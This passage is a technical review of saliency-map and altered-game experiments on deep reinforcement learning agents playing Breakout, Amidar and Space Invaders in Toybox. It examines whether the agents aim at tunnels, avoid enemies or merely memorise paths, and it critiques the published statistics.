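5. Edit the exported state, load it into Toybox and draw a second map, using the same network and the same saliency method.
6. Average the saliency over a box around the object in each map, and compare the averages before and after the edit.

For an object $x$, with a box $B_x$ that contains $|B_x|$ pixels, the average is

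$$\bar{S}_x = \frac{1}{|B_x|}\sum_{(i,j)\in B_x} S(i,j)$$

Toybox gives the centre of every object, so the box can follow an object to its new position. Atrey and colleagues used a box of 25 by 15 pixels for the displayed score in Amidar, and boxes of 7 by 7 for the player and the enemies. As a made-up example, suppose the saliency in an enemy's box adds up to 9.8 before an edit and 2.45 afterwards. Dividing by 49 pixels gives averages of 0.20 and 0.05, a fall of three quarters that two people can agree on even if they disagree about whether the enemy "lights up".

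The boxes can give misleading results when objects are close together. If an enemy's centre is four pixels to the right of the player's, their boxes share 21 of their 49 pixels. The player is almost always salient in Amidar, so some of its saliency would count towards the enemy's average, making nearby enemies seem more important than they are.

Atrey and colleagues reason that the network's learned representation stays fixed during the test, so it should relate to saliency in the same way when the scene changes. If the agent has learned to recognise tunnels, a tunnel should attract similar saliency wherever it is. Similar saliency after the edit supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. A large drop suggests that something besides the concept of a tunnel, such as the tunnel's location, contributed to the first map. One drop doesn't show that the agent has no concept of a tunnel, since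 a tunnel may matter less to its next move when the ball is heading elsewhere.

The procedure suits agents without memory, like those Atrey and colleagues tested. The researchers expect repeated edits to work poorly on recurrent agents, whose memory could carry details of the old scene into the new one.

Comparing the averages also doesn't measure the agent's behaviour, which is the last part of the explanation. To measure it, the experimenter has to resume the game from the edited state and record where the agent sends the ball, which doesn't require a saliency map.

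## Behaviour in altered games, measured without saliency maps

The earliest Toybox experiments used no saliency maps. Foley and colleagues recorded how trained agents played from edited Breakout states. They required an agent that has learned Breakout the way people tend to assume to quickly remove any brick left on its own, return the ball whatever its starting angle, and finish a nearly complete tunnel anywhere in the wall.

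The two PPO agents tested were both trained in Toybox. The one trained for 10 million steps averaged 407 points (standard deviation 86), slightly less than one wall is worth. The one trained for 50 million steps averaged 777 points (standard deviation 154), or 90% of the 864 points available from two walls.

Foley and colleagues ran each condition 30 times because these agents choose their actions partly at random. In every trial the agent had one life, one wall and the equivalent of four minutes of human play. Losing the ball or running out of time counted as a failure.

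### The last brick and the launch angle

To test the first requirement, Foley and colleagues left a single brick on the screen and repeated this for every brick in the wall. An agent that can aim should clear any brick quickly, and about as quickly on the left as on the right. The median time ranged from 20 steps for some bricks to 400 for others. The agent with more training cleared many more bricks quickly, but each agent's slowest bricks took equally long. Neither agent's results were symmetrical, and the researchers saw no other obvious pattern.

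They concluded that the agents aren't particularly good at aiming at a last brick, and suggested several reasons. Some bricks may often be the last one left during training, so the agent gets more practice with them. The agent may have memorised a sequence of actions, or it may have learned only to keep the ball in play. A scripted paddle that always returns the ball but never aims would be a useful comparison. If it hit the last brick as quickly as the agent did, the agent's fast times on some bricks would not be evidence of aiming.

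The agents did better on the launch-angle test. An agent that had memorised one opening should fail when the ball starts in a new direction, while one that has learned to track the ball should cope. Tosch and colleagues, who describe the same test in more detail, changed the angle in steps of 5 degrees, which gives 72 starting directions. Both agents did better than Foley and colleagues had expected. Scores varied a lot from trial to trial, but the agent with more training cleared the whole wall at least once from every angle except horizontal. No player could score from a horizontal launch, because Breakout has no gravity and the ball bounces between the side walls forever.

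This is decent evidence that the agent did not just memorise a single sequence of moves. It is weaker evidence that the agent can handle ball directions it has never seen, because the ball changes direction as it bounces and the agent may have seen many of these directions during training.

When the ball was launched vertically, the agent with more training sometimes kept it going straight up and down the middle of the screen, hitting it repeatedly with the exact centre of the paddle and making no progress. A person would move the paddle slightly to send the ball elsewhere. The behaviour is more consistent with an agent that has learned to keep the ball in play than with one that is trying to hit bricks.

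### Does the agent dig tunnels?

The tunnel test most directly addresses the best-known explanation of Breakout agents, that they exploit tunnels. For each brick in the wall, the researchers removed all the others in its column, so that only that brick blocked a tunnel. An agent that exploits tunnels should aim at that brick, wherever it is.

The median time to remove the brick ranged from 17 to 400 steps, depending on which brick it was. Both agents sent the ball to the same places whatever the board looked like. The agent trained for 10 million steps favoured the right side of the screen, and the one trained for 50 million favoured the centre column. Foley and colleagues rejected the third requirement and described the agents as good at making only "one specific tunnel".

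Tosch and colleagues also report this test for a PPO agent trained for 50 million steps. It cleared one central column very quickly, the column to its left and some bricks at the upper left more slowly, and the remaining bricks more slowly still, all in about the same time. The times again range from 17 to 400 steps, so this may well be the same agent rather than an independent replication. The slow bricks can also be compared only roughly, because both papers colour each brick by the reciprocal of its time. On that scale, 200 and 400 steps become 0.005 and 0.0025, which look almost alike when 17 steps becomes 0.059.

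Whether this refutes "the agent digs tunnels" depends on which claim those words stand for:

- *The agent usually opens a column and gets the ball above the wall.* This describes ordinary play, and the test doesn't count against it. An agent that keeps sending the ball to the centre column will open a tunnel there.
- *The agent aims at a nearly finished tunnel wherever there is one.* The results are good evidence against this for the two agents tested.
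- *The agent recognises a tunnel, but only in the place where it usually digs.* This could be true, but the agents also sent the ball to their favoured places when the opening was elsewhere. A habit of hitting the ball there explains that without any recognition.

Poor aim could also explain some of the failures. The agent might represent the tunnel and still be unable to hit the brick that blocks it, since in the last-brick test it took hundreds of steps to hit some bricks even with nothing else on the screen. Comparing the two tests brick by brick would help, because if the agent hits a brick quickly when it is the only one left but slowly when it blocks a tunnel, aim is not the problem.

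The general version of the claim therefore looks wrong for these agents, though the descriptive version looks fine. Crediting an agent with foresight requires something closer to the general version. However, a DQN agent inspired the original tunnel story, and Foley and colleagues tested only PPO agents.

### Two agents or the whole algorithm?

Foley and colleagues tested one agent for each length of training. The 30 trials cover variation in one agent's play, but not variation between agents from separate training runs. The shift from the right side to the centre might be an effect of longer training, or agents from different runs might just favour different columns.

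In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) measured both kinds of variation. They trained ten agents for each combination of algorithm (A2C, ACKTR or PPO) and game (five ALE games), changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Each agent then played 100 games.

One set of Breakout agents averaged 209.3 points with a standard error of 3.2, but their scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first wall. A standard error shrinks as the number of games grows, and over 1,000 games an error of 3.2 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 100 points. For A2C on Q*bert, the average of 2,425 was among the least common scores because the agents' games fell into two clusters, one on either side of it. In another case, all ten agents had similar, wide distributions, so anyone who compared a few games from each could have mistaken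 luck for a difference between agents. Clary and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution of scores.

Equal scores can also hide different behaviour. Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, looked at this directly with Toybox. For each of eight training algorithms they trained ten agents that differed only in incidental things such as the seed. They took 30 states from the play of an eleventh agent, edited each state in dozens of ways (39 in Breakout, 70 in Amidar and 88 in Space Invaders), and checked whether the ten agents chose the same action. With one action drawn from each of $N$ agents, their measure comes down to

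$$R = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 N}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the chosen actions in bits. If all ten agents choose the same action, $H$ is 0 and $R$ is 1. If seven go left and three go right, $H$ is 0.88 and $R$ is 0.73.

After 10 million frames of Breakout, the A2C agents' average $R$ was 0.733 in unedited states and 0.666 in edited ones. The PPO agents averaged 0.497 and 0.509. These PPO scores are very low, since ten agents picking at random from Breakout's four actions would average about 0.47. But PPO agents choose their actions partly at random, which $R$ also counts as disagreement. Many moves also make no difference while the ball is far from the paddle. Avery and colleagues acknowledge that agents could follow the same strategy through different moves, but they think this is implausible.

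High agreement doesn't indicate skill either. Agents trained with VSARSA, one of the weakest algorithms in the comparison, agreed almost perfectly in Breakout, and DQN agents agreed almost perfectly after only 50,000 frames, when they were still repeating one default action.

We can therefore safely conclude only that these two agents failed the tunnel test. Someone would have to run it on many seeds before concluding that PPO agents generally fail it. They wouldn't have to start from scratch, because the Toybox repository links to frozen copies of its sample behavioural tests.

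### One shield in Space Invaders

Tosch and colleagues also asked whether a Space Invaders agent uses its shields for cover. The player moves along the bottom of the screen and can shelter from enemy fire under three shields. If the agent goes to them for cover, it should spend more time under the remaining shield when the other two are gone.

The researchers ran this test once for each shield, and added one condition with all three shields and one with none. They recorded the agent's horizontal position as well as its score, because two agents can earn the same score from different places. The agent's preferred positions didn't appear to change in any condition.

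The agent seems to have learned where to stand but not what a shield is for. Annasamy and Sycara's Space Invaders agent likewise kept to its usual place after they rearranged the aliens. The Toybox test is weak evidence, though, because an agent that could use a shield might not use one when the game puts little pressure on it to hide. Tosch and colleagues found that even random actions do fairly well in Toybox's version, and they list Space Invaders as a negative result.

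### Enemies off their usual routes in Amidar

In Amidar the question was whether an agent had learned to avoid enemies. Tosch and colleagues took an A2C agent trained with the usual lookup-table enemies and had it play against four kinds of movement:

- the lookup table itself
- "Amidar movement", the rule that people believe the game intends, in which an enemy travels diagonally across the board and reverses its vertical or horizontal direction at the edges
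- random movement, with a new direction chosen at every junction
- pursuit, in which the enemy wanders at random until it has the player in its line of sight and then chases it

An agent that avoids enemies by looking at where they are should cope with all four rules, at least for a while. From the ordinary start, the agent made easy progress early on under every rule. This is a weak test, because the enemies start far from the player and take time to reach it.

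The researchers therefore placed the enemies close to the player, so that they could "gang up" on it. The agent did surprisingly well. It used up its jumps at the beginning of the game, which let it get past the enemies around it. The researchers then disabled the jump button. This made little difference from the ordinary start, but with the enemies nearby, the agent died quickly under every rule except the lookup table.

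In the exceptional condition, the enemies teleported back to their usual routes, so they never really attacked the player together. The agent was playing something close to an ordinary game, so its survival is not evidence that it had memorised those routes.

The quick deaths under the other rules are better evidence, but they could have another cause. A player who starts next to five enemies and can't jump may have no way out, and Tosch and colleagues don't report how long a person would last. A fairer test would pause an ordinary game when the enemies are near, disable jumping, and compare the lookup table with the other rules from there. If the agent escaped only the lookup-table enemies, memorised routes would be the natural explanation.

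The jumps are ambiguous too. The agent may press the button because enemies are close, or it may press it at the start of every game. Counting jumps from the ordinary start would distinguish between these. Tosch and colleagues cautiously conclude that the agents had "not necessarily" learned to avoid enemies so much as to memorise their paths, which seems about right.

### When one coloured line stops the agent

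The agent might also have memorised its own route. If so, it wouldn't need to know anything about enemies in a deterministic game like Amidar. The best evidence on this comes from Witty and colleagues, who studied DQN agents playing Intervenidar.

The researchers made five kinds of change to the game before play began, and tested each on an agent trained for about 50 million actions, by which point its reward had stopped improving. They hypothesized that the agent had learned a general policy for Amidar and would therefore earn roughly its usual reward, since each change was small and none made the game much harder. To check that the altered games were learnable, they also trained a benchmark agent on each kind of change.

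| Change before play begins | Benchmark agent's reward, as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|
| Add one vertical line to the board | 94% |
| Colour in one to four lines | 77% |
| Start the player in a random place | 90% |
| Move one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |

The last figure is odd, because fewer enemies should make the game easier, and it makes that benchmark useless for comparison. The other figures suggest that the network could learn to play those versions of the game well.

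The agent trained on the normal game did badly in the altered games, especially when it started in a new place or with some lines already coloured. In one example, colouring a single line cut its reward to about a tenth. In these games it mostly stood still, and it often died without completing a line.

This behaviour suggests that the agent had memorised its own path. The network had only encountered the opening position with no lines coloured, and it apparently had no useful response to anything else. Memorised enemy routes can't explain the behaviour, because colouring a line doesn't move the enemies.

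Witty and colleagues also compared what the network expected to earn with what it went on to earn:

$$\text{VEE}_\pi(s) = \hat{v}(s) - v_\pi(s)$$

Here $\hat{v}(s)$ is the network's estimate for state $s$, and $v_\pi(s)$ is the reward the agent collects from that state onward. In the normal game, the errors were small and evenly spread around zero. In altered games, the network always overestimated the reward, and the overestimates were largest where the rewards were lowest.

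All of these edits create unreachable states. The researchers also tested the agent in off-policy states, which can occur in real play. They had it take 10 or 20 random actions partway through a game, or take over games started by other agents or human players. It again overestimated its prospects, but less badly, and its games lasted longer than after the edits. So the unreachable states probably explain only part of the failure.

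Changing the training helped more than changing the network. An agent that began each training game with 50 random actions beat the baseline in every condition, and scored nearly twice as much in edited games and in games that people had begun. This fits the idea that agents memorise a path, because an agent that starts from many different positions can't rely on one path. Training for longer slightly reduced performance in altered games but raised it in the normal game.

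In the 2021 journal version, Witty and colleagues express doubts about DQNs in particular. The weakness seems to extend beyond DQNs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that several kinds of agent performed worse on most of 32 altered tasks in 17 Atari games.

Two of Witty's co-authors drew conclusions about explanation from the Amidar results. Lee (2020) argues in *Building an Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent* that explaining an agent means asking what it would have done in different circumstances. The agent played so badly after each edit that he found generating explanations of its behaviour "impossible". Littman concludes in a set of lecture slides, *Assessing the Robustness of Deep RL Algorithms*, that the agent had "learned a path" rather than the rules the group had expected to find, such as avoiding enemies and seeking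 out unfilled lines.

Lee's conclusion is too strong if Littman is right. "It learned a path" is an explanation, and it can be tested because it implies that the agent will falter when an edit takes it off that path. The edits ruled out only the kind of explanation the group had hoped for, in which the agent has reasons that a human player would recognise.

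## Saliency in altered games: shifted bricks and moved enemies

Atrey and colleagues also studied tunnels and enemies, but they measured saliency maps instead of the agent's play. They moved the tunnel in Breakout and the enemies in Amidar, and checked whether the saliency changed as the usual explanations predict.

### The agents and their maps

The researchers trained A2C agents for 40 million iterations using the default settings of OpenAI Baselines, a public collection of training programs. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network's weights, was 0.0007 on a linear schedule. They capped the gradient's size at 0.5 so that one unusual batch of frames couldn't change the network too much.

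They describe one training set-up and don't mention repeating it with other seeds, so the results appear to come from one agent per game.

Atrey and colleagues say they drew Jacobian, perturbation and object maps from the same altered states in every case study. But the only Breakout maps they identify by type are perturbation maps, and the appendix gives results for the other two methods only for Amidar, so it is unclear whether the Breakout result holds for all three.

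### Moving the tunnel

To test the tunnel hypothesis, Atrey and colleagues started from a Breakout frame with high saliency on a tunnel and altered the game in four ways:

- They mirrored the wall from left to right and left the ball and paddle where they were.
- They mirrored the wall, ball and paddle together.
- They slid the wall sideways by different distances.
- They slid the wall and also moved the ball and paddle to the far left.

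If the agent responds to tunnels in general, the bright patch should move with the tunnel. In both mirrored versions, the saliency around the tunnel differed from the original in pattern and intensity. Sliding the wall to the left made the tunnel less salient, and sliding it to the right made it more so. The paddle was on the right in that frame, so the tunnel might have been brighter because it was near the paddle. The researchers checked this by moving the ball and paddle to the left, and the saliency still wasn't symmetrical.

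They conclude that location confounds the link between tunnels and saliency, or at least that the link depends heavily on location. This seems right. They also write that the tunnel's presence is not responsible for the intensity of the saliency in the original frame, but the maps don't establish that. The maps show that a tunnel isn't enough to produce a bright patch, but it could still be necessary for one.

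A saliency map made with the original tunnel filled in would help show what the network is responding to. If the patch stayed bright over the intact wall, the network would be responding to the location. If the patch disappeared, the network would be responding to a tunnel, but only in that place. Atrey and colleagues don't describe such a map.

Mirroring everything is the cleanest of the four edits because it keeps the shot from the paddle to the tunnel the same. Breakout's wall spans the screen, so sliding it leaves a gap at one end unless the bricks wrap around, and the ball can pass through that gap. The researchers don't explain in the text how they handled this or whether they redrew the earlier frames in the network's input. If they mirrored only the newest frame, the ball would seem to jump across the screen.

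For Breakout, Atrey and colleagues present only pictures as evidence, with no box averages or statistical test. Saliency on a tunnel site can also change a lot without any edit to the game. In the sequence that Greydanus and colleagues described, the site went from fairly dark to bright within 20 frames. A convincing comparison would cover many frames and show that moving the tunnel changes saliency more than ordinary play does.

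It's also uncertain whether the bright patch belongs to the actor or the critic. The text of an earlier version of the paper says that red regions are important for choosing actions, but the caption assigns blue to action selection and red to reward estimation. Atrey and colleagues dropped the sentence from the later version and kept the caption's colours. If the patch is red and the caption is right, the map shows what affects the agent's estimate of reward, so it isn't direct evidence of aiming.

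### Should the saliency have followed the tunnel?

The test relies on Atrey and colleagues' premise that a tunnel should attract similar saliency wherever it is, because the network is fixed. They write that learned policies "should be semantically invariant" when an experimenter manipulates the game.

A fixed network can still treat two places on the screen differently. For example, if a network multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the Jacobian saliency of a pixel is the size of its weight. Moving a tunnel across the screen wouldn't change the map, so the bright patch would stay where it was.

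The agents' network is more complicated, but it can also learn separate weights for separate places. Its convolutional layers reduce the screen to 64 grids of 7 by 7 numbers, one grid for each filter in the last layer. A fully connected layer of 512 units then takes in all 3,136 numbers. Before its threshold, and leaving out a constant, each unit computes

$$h = \sum_{u,v,c} W_{uvc}\,\phi_{uvc}$$

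where $\phi_{uvc}$ is the response of filter $c$ at grid cell $(u,v)$. Every cell has its own weight $W_{uvc}$. A filter that responds to gaps in the wall can respond equally to a gap on the left and one on the right, but the two responses then meet different weights.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that such a filter outputs 1 for a sharp gap and 0 for a blurred one, and that its output feeds directly into one logit with a weight of 2.0 on the left and 0.1 on the right. Blurring the left gap changes the logit by 2.0, which gives a perturbation saliency of 2.0. Blurring the right gap changes it by 0.1, which gives a saliency of 0.005. The left gap is 400 times as salient, although the filter detects both equally well. The map would accurately show what the logit depends on.

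This possibility is well known in image recognition. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, note that fully connected layers can exploit absolute position, and show that convolutional layers can too. They placed the same image patch at the top left or bottom right of a picture and trained a network to tell the two positions apart. The network had one convolutional layer with a single 5 by 5 filter, followed by an operation that kept only the largest response. That operation discards location, so the network should have had to guess, but it classified the position perfectly.

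The network could classify a pattern's location because of the picture's edges. When a filter slides across a picture without padding, its outer weights never line up with some of the pixels near the border, so it can miss a pattern there that it would detect elsewhere. Stacking layers spreads this effect inward. In another experiment, ResNet-18, a standard network, could still classify the location after the researchers added a 128-pixel border on every side.

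*Impoola* (2025) found similar evidence in game-playing agents. When the whole screen shifted by a few pixels in Bigfish, a game in the Procgen benchmark, the action probabilities of PPO agents changed less if their network averaged each filter's responses over the entire grid, which removes the separate weights for each cell.

Fully connected layers don't always make a network sensitive to location, though. *Tracking translation invariance in CNNs* (2021) found that these layers reduced a network's sensitivity to shifts even more than the convolutional layers did. Training can teach a network to treat positions alike, but it may do little to teach this to an agent that nearly always digs in the same place.

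So the premise is a hypothesis about the agent, and the map alone can't test it. The experimenter also needs to know what the agent does with the moved tunnel:

| | Agent aims at the moved tunnel | Agent doesn't aim at it |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency follows the tunnel | Supports a general tunnel strategy | Saliency is a poor guide to aiming |
| Saliency doesn't follow | The map misses something the agent uses | The policy may be tied to a location, and the map reflects this |

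Atrey and colleagues' result belongs in the bottom row, but it could belong in either column because they didn't measure where the agent sent the ball. The bottom-right cell seems more likely, because the PPO agent that Tosch and colleagues tested opened one central column of bricks much faster than most others. But that agent was trained with a different algorithm.

The result therefore counts against the explanation that this agent aims at tunnels wherever they are, but it isn't yet evidence that the saliency map misrepresented the network. To help find out whether it did, researchers could run the behavioural tunnel test on the same A2C agent and compare each tunnel's saliency with how quickly the agent opened it.

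### Do nearby enemies light up?

In Amidar, the researchers had noticed that enemies close to the player tended to be more salient. From this they hypothesized that the agent had learned to look for nearby enemies and avoided collisions as a result.

They first recorded 1,000 frames of one unaltered episode. For each of the five enemies, they measured the object saliency and the Manhattan distance to the player (horizontal plus vertical distance, in pixels). They then moved salient enemies closer to the player and farther away, and measured the saliency again.

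For each enemy they fitted a straight line to saliency against distance. The slope is the change in saliency per unit of distance. The correlation coefficient $r$ runs from −1 to 1 and is negative if closer enemies are more salient. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were really none, assuming that the measurements are independent. Atrey and colleagues report these results for object saliency:

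| Enemy | r, observed | r, moved | p, observed | p, moved | Slope, observed | Slope, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | 0.26 | 0.97 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | 0.35 | 0.68 | −0.001 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | 1.59 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.79 | 0.004 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | 8.26 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.75 | −0.008 | −0.011 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.001 | −0.033 |

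They write that there is clearly no correlation between saliency and distance, and that the human impression was spurious. The observed figures for enemies 1 and 5 fit this well. Enemy 4 doesn't fit, since it was more salient when close, with a tiny p-value. Enemy 3 was slightly more salient when far away.

Enemy 2 has the strongest correlation in the table and the weakest evidence for it, which can't both be right. The standard test converts $r$ into

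$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of measurements, and gets the p-value from $t$. With $n = 1{,}000$ and enemy 4's $r$ of −0.275, $t$ is −9.04 and p is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁹, as printed. The other observed rows also agree with the formula, allowing for rounding, except for enemy 2. Its $r$ of −0.298 gives a $t$ of −9.86 and a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻²², not 0.35.

Atrey and colleagues print an $r$ of −0.298 for enemy 2 in both versions, but the figure is probably missing a zero, because an $r$ of −0.0298 gives a $t$ of −0.94 and a p-value of 0.35. This correction is inferred from the arithmetic. If it is right, there was practically no correlation for enemy 2, and enemy 4 is the only one of the five with a sizeable correlation.

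### The other two kinds of map

Atrey and colleagues say they also found no correlation with perturbation or Jacobian saliency. Their appendix tables are less clear-cut. These are the correlations in the 1,000 observed frames:

| Enemy | Perturbation r | p | Jacobian r | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.204 | 7.04 × 10⁻¹⁰ | −0.055 | 0.08 |
| 2 | −0.191 | 1.09 × 10⁻⁹ | −0.145 | 4.17 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | −0.283 | 6.04 × 10⁻²⁰ | −0.113 | 3.57 × 10⁻⁴ |
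| 4 | −0.320 | 2.57 × 10⁻²⁵ | −0.087 | 5.97 × 10⁻³ |
| 5 | −0.217 | 3.44 × 10⁻¹² | −0.076 | 0.02 |

All ten correlations are negative, as the hypothesis predicts. The p-value for enemy 1's perturbation saliency is about ten times too large for its $r$, which looks like another misprint but does not affect the conclusion.

For the perturbation maps, a linear fit to distance accounts for between 4% and 10% of the variation in saliency ($r^2$). It is fair to call these correlations weak, and the captions describe the causal dependence as "at best" very weak, but "no correlation" is inaccurate. If the researchers were watching perturbation maps when they got the impression that close enemies are more salient, they had some basis for it.

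Either of two measurement effects could make nearby enemies seem more salient even if they didn't affect the network's output, so the correlation doesn't show that the agent was looking for them. A blur centred on an enemy also smudges a player standing next to it, and the player is almost always salient. The boxes used to measure saliency also overlap at short distances. Object saliency paints over one object at a time, so the blurring problem should affect it less, and its correlations are less consistent. A simple check would be to leave out the frames in which the player and an enemy are almost touching.

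Moving the enemies should help separate these explanations, but the results are mostly inconclusive. For perturbation saliency, the correlation for enemy 1 was in the predicted direction ($r = -0.126$, $p = 0.01$), while the p-values for the other four enemies ranged from 0.16 to 0.98. Even if distance never matters, ten independent tests across the object and perturbation maps would have about a 10% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.01 or lower, so the enemy 1 result is weak evidence of an effect.

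According to the appendix, enemy 1 was salient more often than the others and therefore gave a larger sample. The appendix doesn't list the sample sizes, but the same formula gives rough estimates from the printed figures. For enemy 5, a p-value of 0.47 corresponds to a $t$ of about −0.72, which with an object-saliency $r$ of −0.063 implies about 133 measurements. The estimates are roughly 100 to 165 for each of enemies 2 to 4, and 370 to 500 for enemy 1 based on its perturbation figures.

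These samples are too small to reliably rule out a weak effect. With 130 independent measurements, a real correlation of −0.2 would fail to reach the usual 5% significance threshold more than a third of the time. A high p-value for enemies 2 to 5 is therefore compatible with an effect about as large as some in the observed perturbation data.

Two perturbation rows are also inconsistent. After the moves, enemy 4 has a slope of −0.005 and an $r$ of 0.003, while enemy 5 has a slope of −0.083 and an $r$ of 0.032. A fitted line's slope always has the same sign as $r$, so at least one number in each pair must be wrong. This hardly matters because both correlations are so close to zero.

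For Jacobian saliency, the slope, p-value and $r$ after the moves are all exactly 0 for all five enemies. Atrey and colleagues take this to suggest that distance doesn't affect Jacobian saliency. But a correlation of exactly 0 would have a p-value of 1, not 0. If the measured saliency never changed, $r$ would be undefined, because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

The zeros may therefore come from the measurement or the analysis code and be weak evidence about the agent. For example, the program could have rounded very small values to zero, or failed to recompute the map after moving the enemy.

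### Why the tiny p-values prove little

The p-values in the observed data look overwhelming, but they are calculated as if the 1,000 frames were independent measurements. An enemy moves only a little from one frame to the next, so its distance changes slowly, and its saliency may too. Two slowly changing series can rise and fall together for a while by chance, and treating each frame as independent then counts the same coincidence many times.

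*Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, 2019) describes this problem in brain scans. Autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own earlier values, reduces the effective number of measurements. *Assessing time series correlation significance* likewise warns that a standard test overstates significance when consecutive observations depend on each other.

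A simple correction, which climate researchers use in *Seasonally-reversed trends in the subtropical Northwestern Pacific linked to asymmetric AMO influences*, amounts to replacing $n$ with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-a_1a_2}{1+a_1a_2}$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the correlations of each series with itself one step earlier. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* uses a more general estimate of the effective sample size, which includes longer delays, and puts it into the same $t$ formula.

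Atrey and colleagues don't report the autocorrelations, so the size of the correction is unknown. If both were 0.95, the 1,000 frames would be equivalent to about 51 independent ones, and enemy 4's object-saliency correlation of −0.275 would have a p-value of about 0.05 instead of 8 × 10⁻¹⁹. If both were 0.99, the effective sample would be about 10 and the p-value about 0.44.

The agreement among the five enemies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all five distances depend on the position of the same player in the same episode, and one unusual stretch of play could affect every row. The observed data therefore don't establish whether close enemies are more salient. The correction makes the correlations uncertain, but it doesn't show that they are zero.

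### Distance and danger

Atrey and colleagues argue that causation almost always requires statistical dependence, so the lack of a correlation already made a causal effect unlikely. But $r$ measures only linear relationships, and an agent's response to close enemies might not be linear.

If an enemy's distance from the player is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 pixels, and its saliency is 1 within 5 pixels and 0 otherwise, the correlation $r$ between distance and saliency is only about −0.38, even though distance completely determines saliency. Any measurement noise would weaken the correlation further. A better test of the hypothesis would compare the saliency of very close enemies with that of all the others.

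Distance is also an imperfect measure of danger. An enemy 10 pixels away may be moving away from the player or be on a parallel line with no quick route across, while one 40 pixels away may be about to meet the player at the next junction. An agent that tracked threats well could respond more to the farther enemy, which would count against the hypothesis in this test.

An agent might also avoid collisions by memorising enemies' routes rather than tracking their positions, as Tosch and colleagues suspected of their A2C agent. Low saliency on a nearby enemy could then accurately reflect how the network plays. The distance experiment can't show whether it does, because it doesn't measure whether moving an enemy changed the agent's next moves or survival time.

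A better version would use widely separated frames from many games and several agents. It would move each enemy along the lines of the maze, redraw all the frames in the network's input, and record both the saliency and the agent's next moves. Atrey and colleagues have published their code, so someone could start by rerunning the Jacobian measurement to find out where the zeros come from.

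## Saliency and reward together: altering the displayed score in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues measured both the agent's saliency maps and how well it played in one of their three case studies, which concerns the score displayed on the screen in Amidar. The player's sprite is almost always salient in this game, and they were surprised to find that the score was often just as salient.

They suggested that the agent might have learned to associate a rising score with higher reward, or that it might have built a lookup table linking scores to actions. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats its route has the same score each time it reaches a given place, and a rule such as "turn left at 120 points" would work.

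Atrey and colleagues merged these into one hypothesis: the score is salient, so the agent has learned to use it to guide its movement around the board and therefore follows similar paths from game to game. This is much closer to the lookup table. An agent could expect more reward at higher scores without using the score to decide where to move.

### Four false scores

Toybox lets a script overwrite the score without moving the player or the enemies. Atrey and colleagues did this in four ways:

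- *Intermittent reset:* the score goes back to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- *Random:* the score changes to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- *Fixed:* the script picks a score from 0 to 200 and keeps it for the whole game.
- *Countdown:* the score starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 points at every step.

For the first 1,000 steps, they recorded the accumulated reward and the average saliency in a 25-by-15-pixel box around the score, and averaged both over 50 samples. If the agent died before step 1,000, they carried its last reward forward and set the saliency to zero for the remaining steps.

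If the script draws a new number at every step, the countdown lowers the score by 10.5 points per step on average, and the score reaches zero after about 286 steps. If it draws one number per game, any number above 3 brings the score to zero before step 1,000. The researchers don't say what the screen shows once the score reaches zero. If it shows 0, the countdown becomes a fixed score for much of the game.

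The researchers also don't explain how they kept the false score out of the reward, which is usually the change in the score. If the false score did affect the reward, replacing a score of 40 with 150 could register as a gain of 110 points, and resetting the score to 0 or lowering it in the countdown could register as a loss. The recorded reward in the reset and countdown conditions could then be lower even if the agent played as well as before. However, the researchers attribute most of the differences in reward to early deaths, which this error wouldn't cause.

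### Reward fell, but saliency hardly changed

Accumulated reward differed from the original game in all four conditions. Atrey and colleagues describe "differing levels of degraded performance" and single out the reset and random scores, which both jump around, as harmful. But the saliency of the score followed that in the original game very closely in every condition. They report similar trends for perturbation and Jacobian saliency.

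The score stayed salient even when it never rose, so it is fairly clear that a rising score isn't what makes it salient.

The researchers also checked whether saliency changed more when reward did. For each step $t$ they took the difference between the altered and the original game in reward, $\Delta R_t$, and in saliency, $\Delta S_t$, and calculated the correlation between the two. Atrey and colleagues give these results in their appendix:

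| Score | Object r | p | Perturbation r | p | Jacobian r | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | 0.274 | 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁸ | −0.10 | 1.52 × 10⁻³ | 0.149 | 2.26 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Random | 0.142 | 6.95 × 10⁻⁶ | −0.02 | 0.49 | 0.281 | 1.21 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Fixed | 0.041 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.286 | 2.51 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Countdown | 0.119 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | −0.09 | 6.73 × 10⁻³ | 0.261 | 5.31 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

The main text says that the object-saliency correlations have insignificant p-values "for all but one intervention", but in the table only the correlation for the fixed score is insignificant at the usual 5% threshold. The sentence probably should have said "significant". Across all three kinds of map, nine of the twelve correlations are significant at that threshold.

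The correlations are still weak. The largest for object saliency is 0.274, so a straight-line relationship accounts for 7.5% of the variation ($0.274^2 = 0.075$). The largest in the whole table, 0.286, accounts for 8.2%. The p-values are consistent with a sample of 1,000, one measurement per step, so they have the same problem as in the enemy-distance test, which is that the frames aren't independent. The problem is probably worse here because accumulated reward changes slowly.

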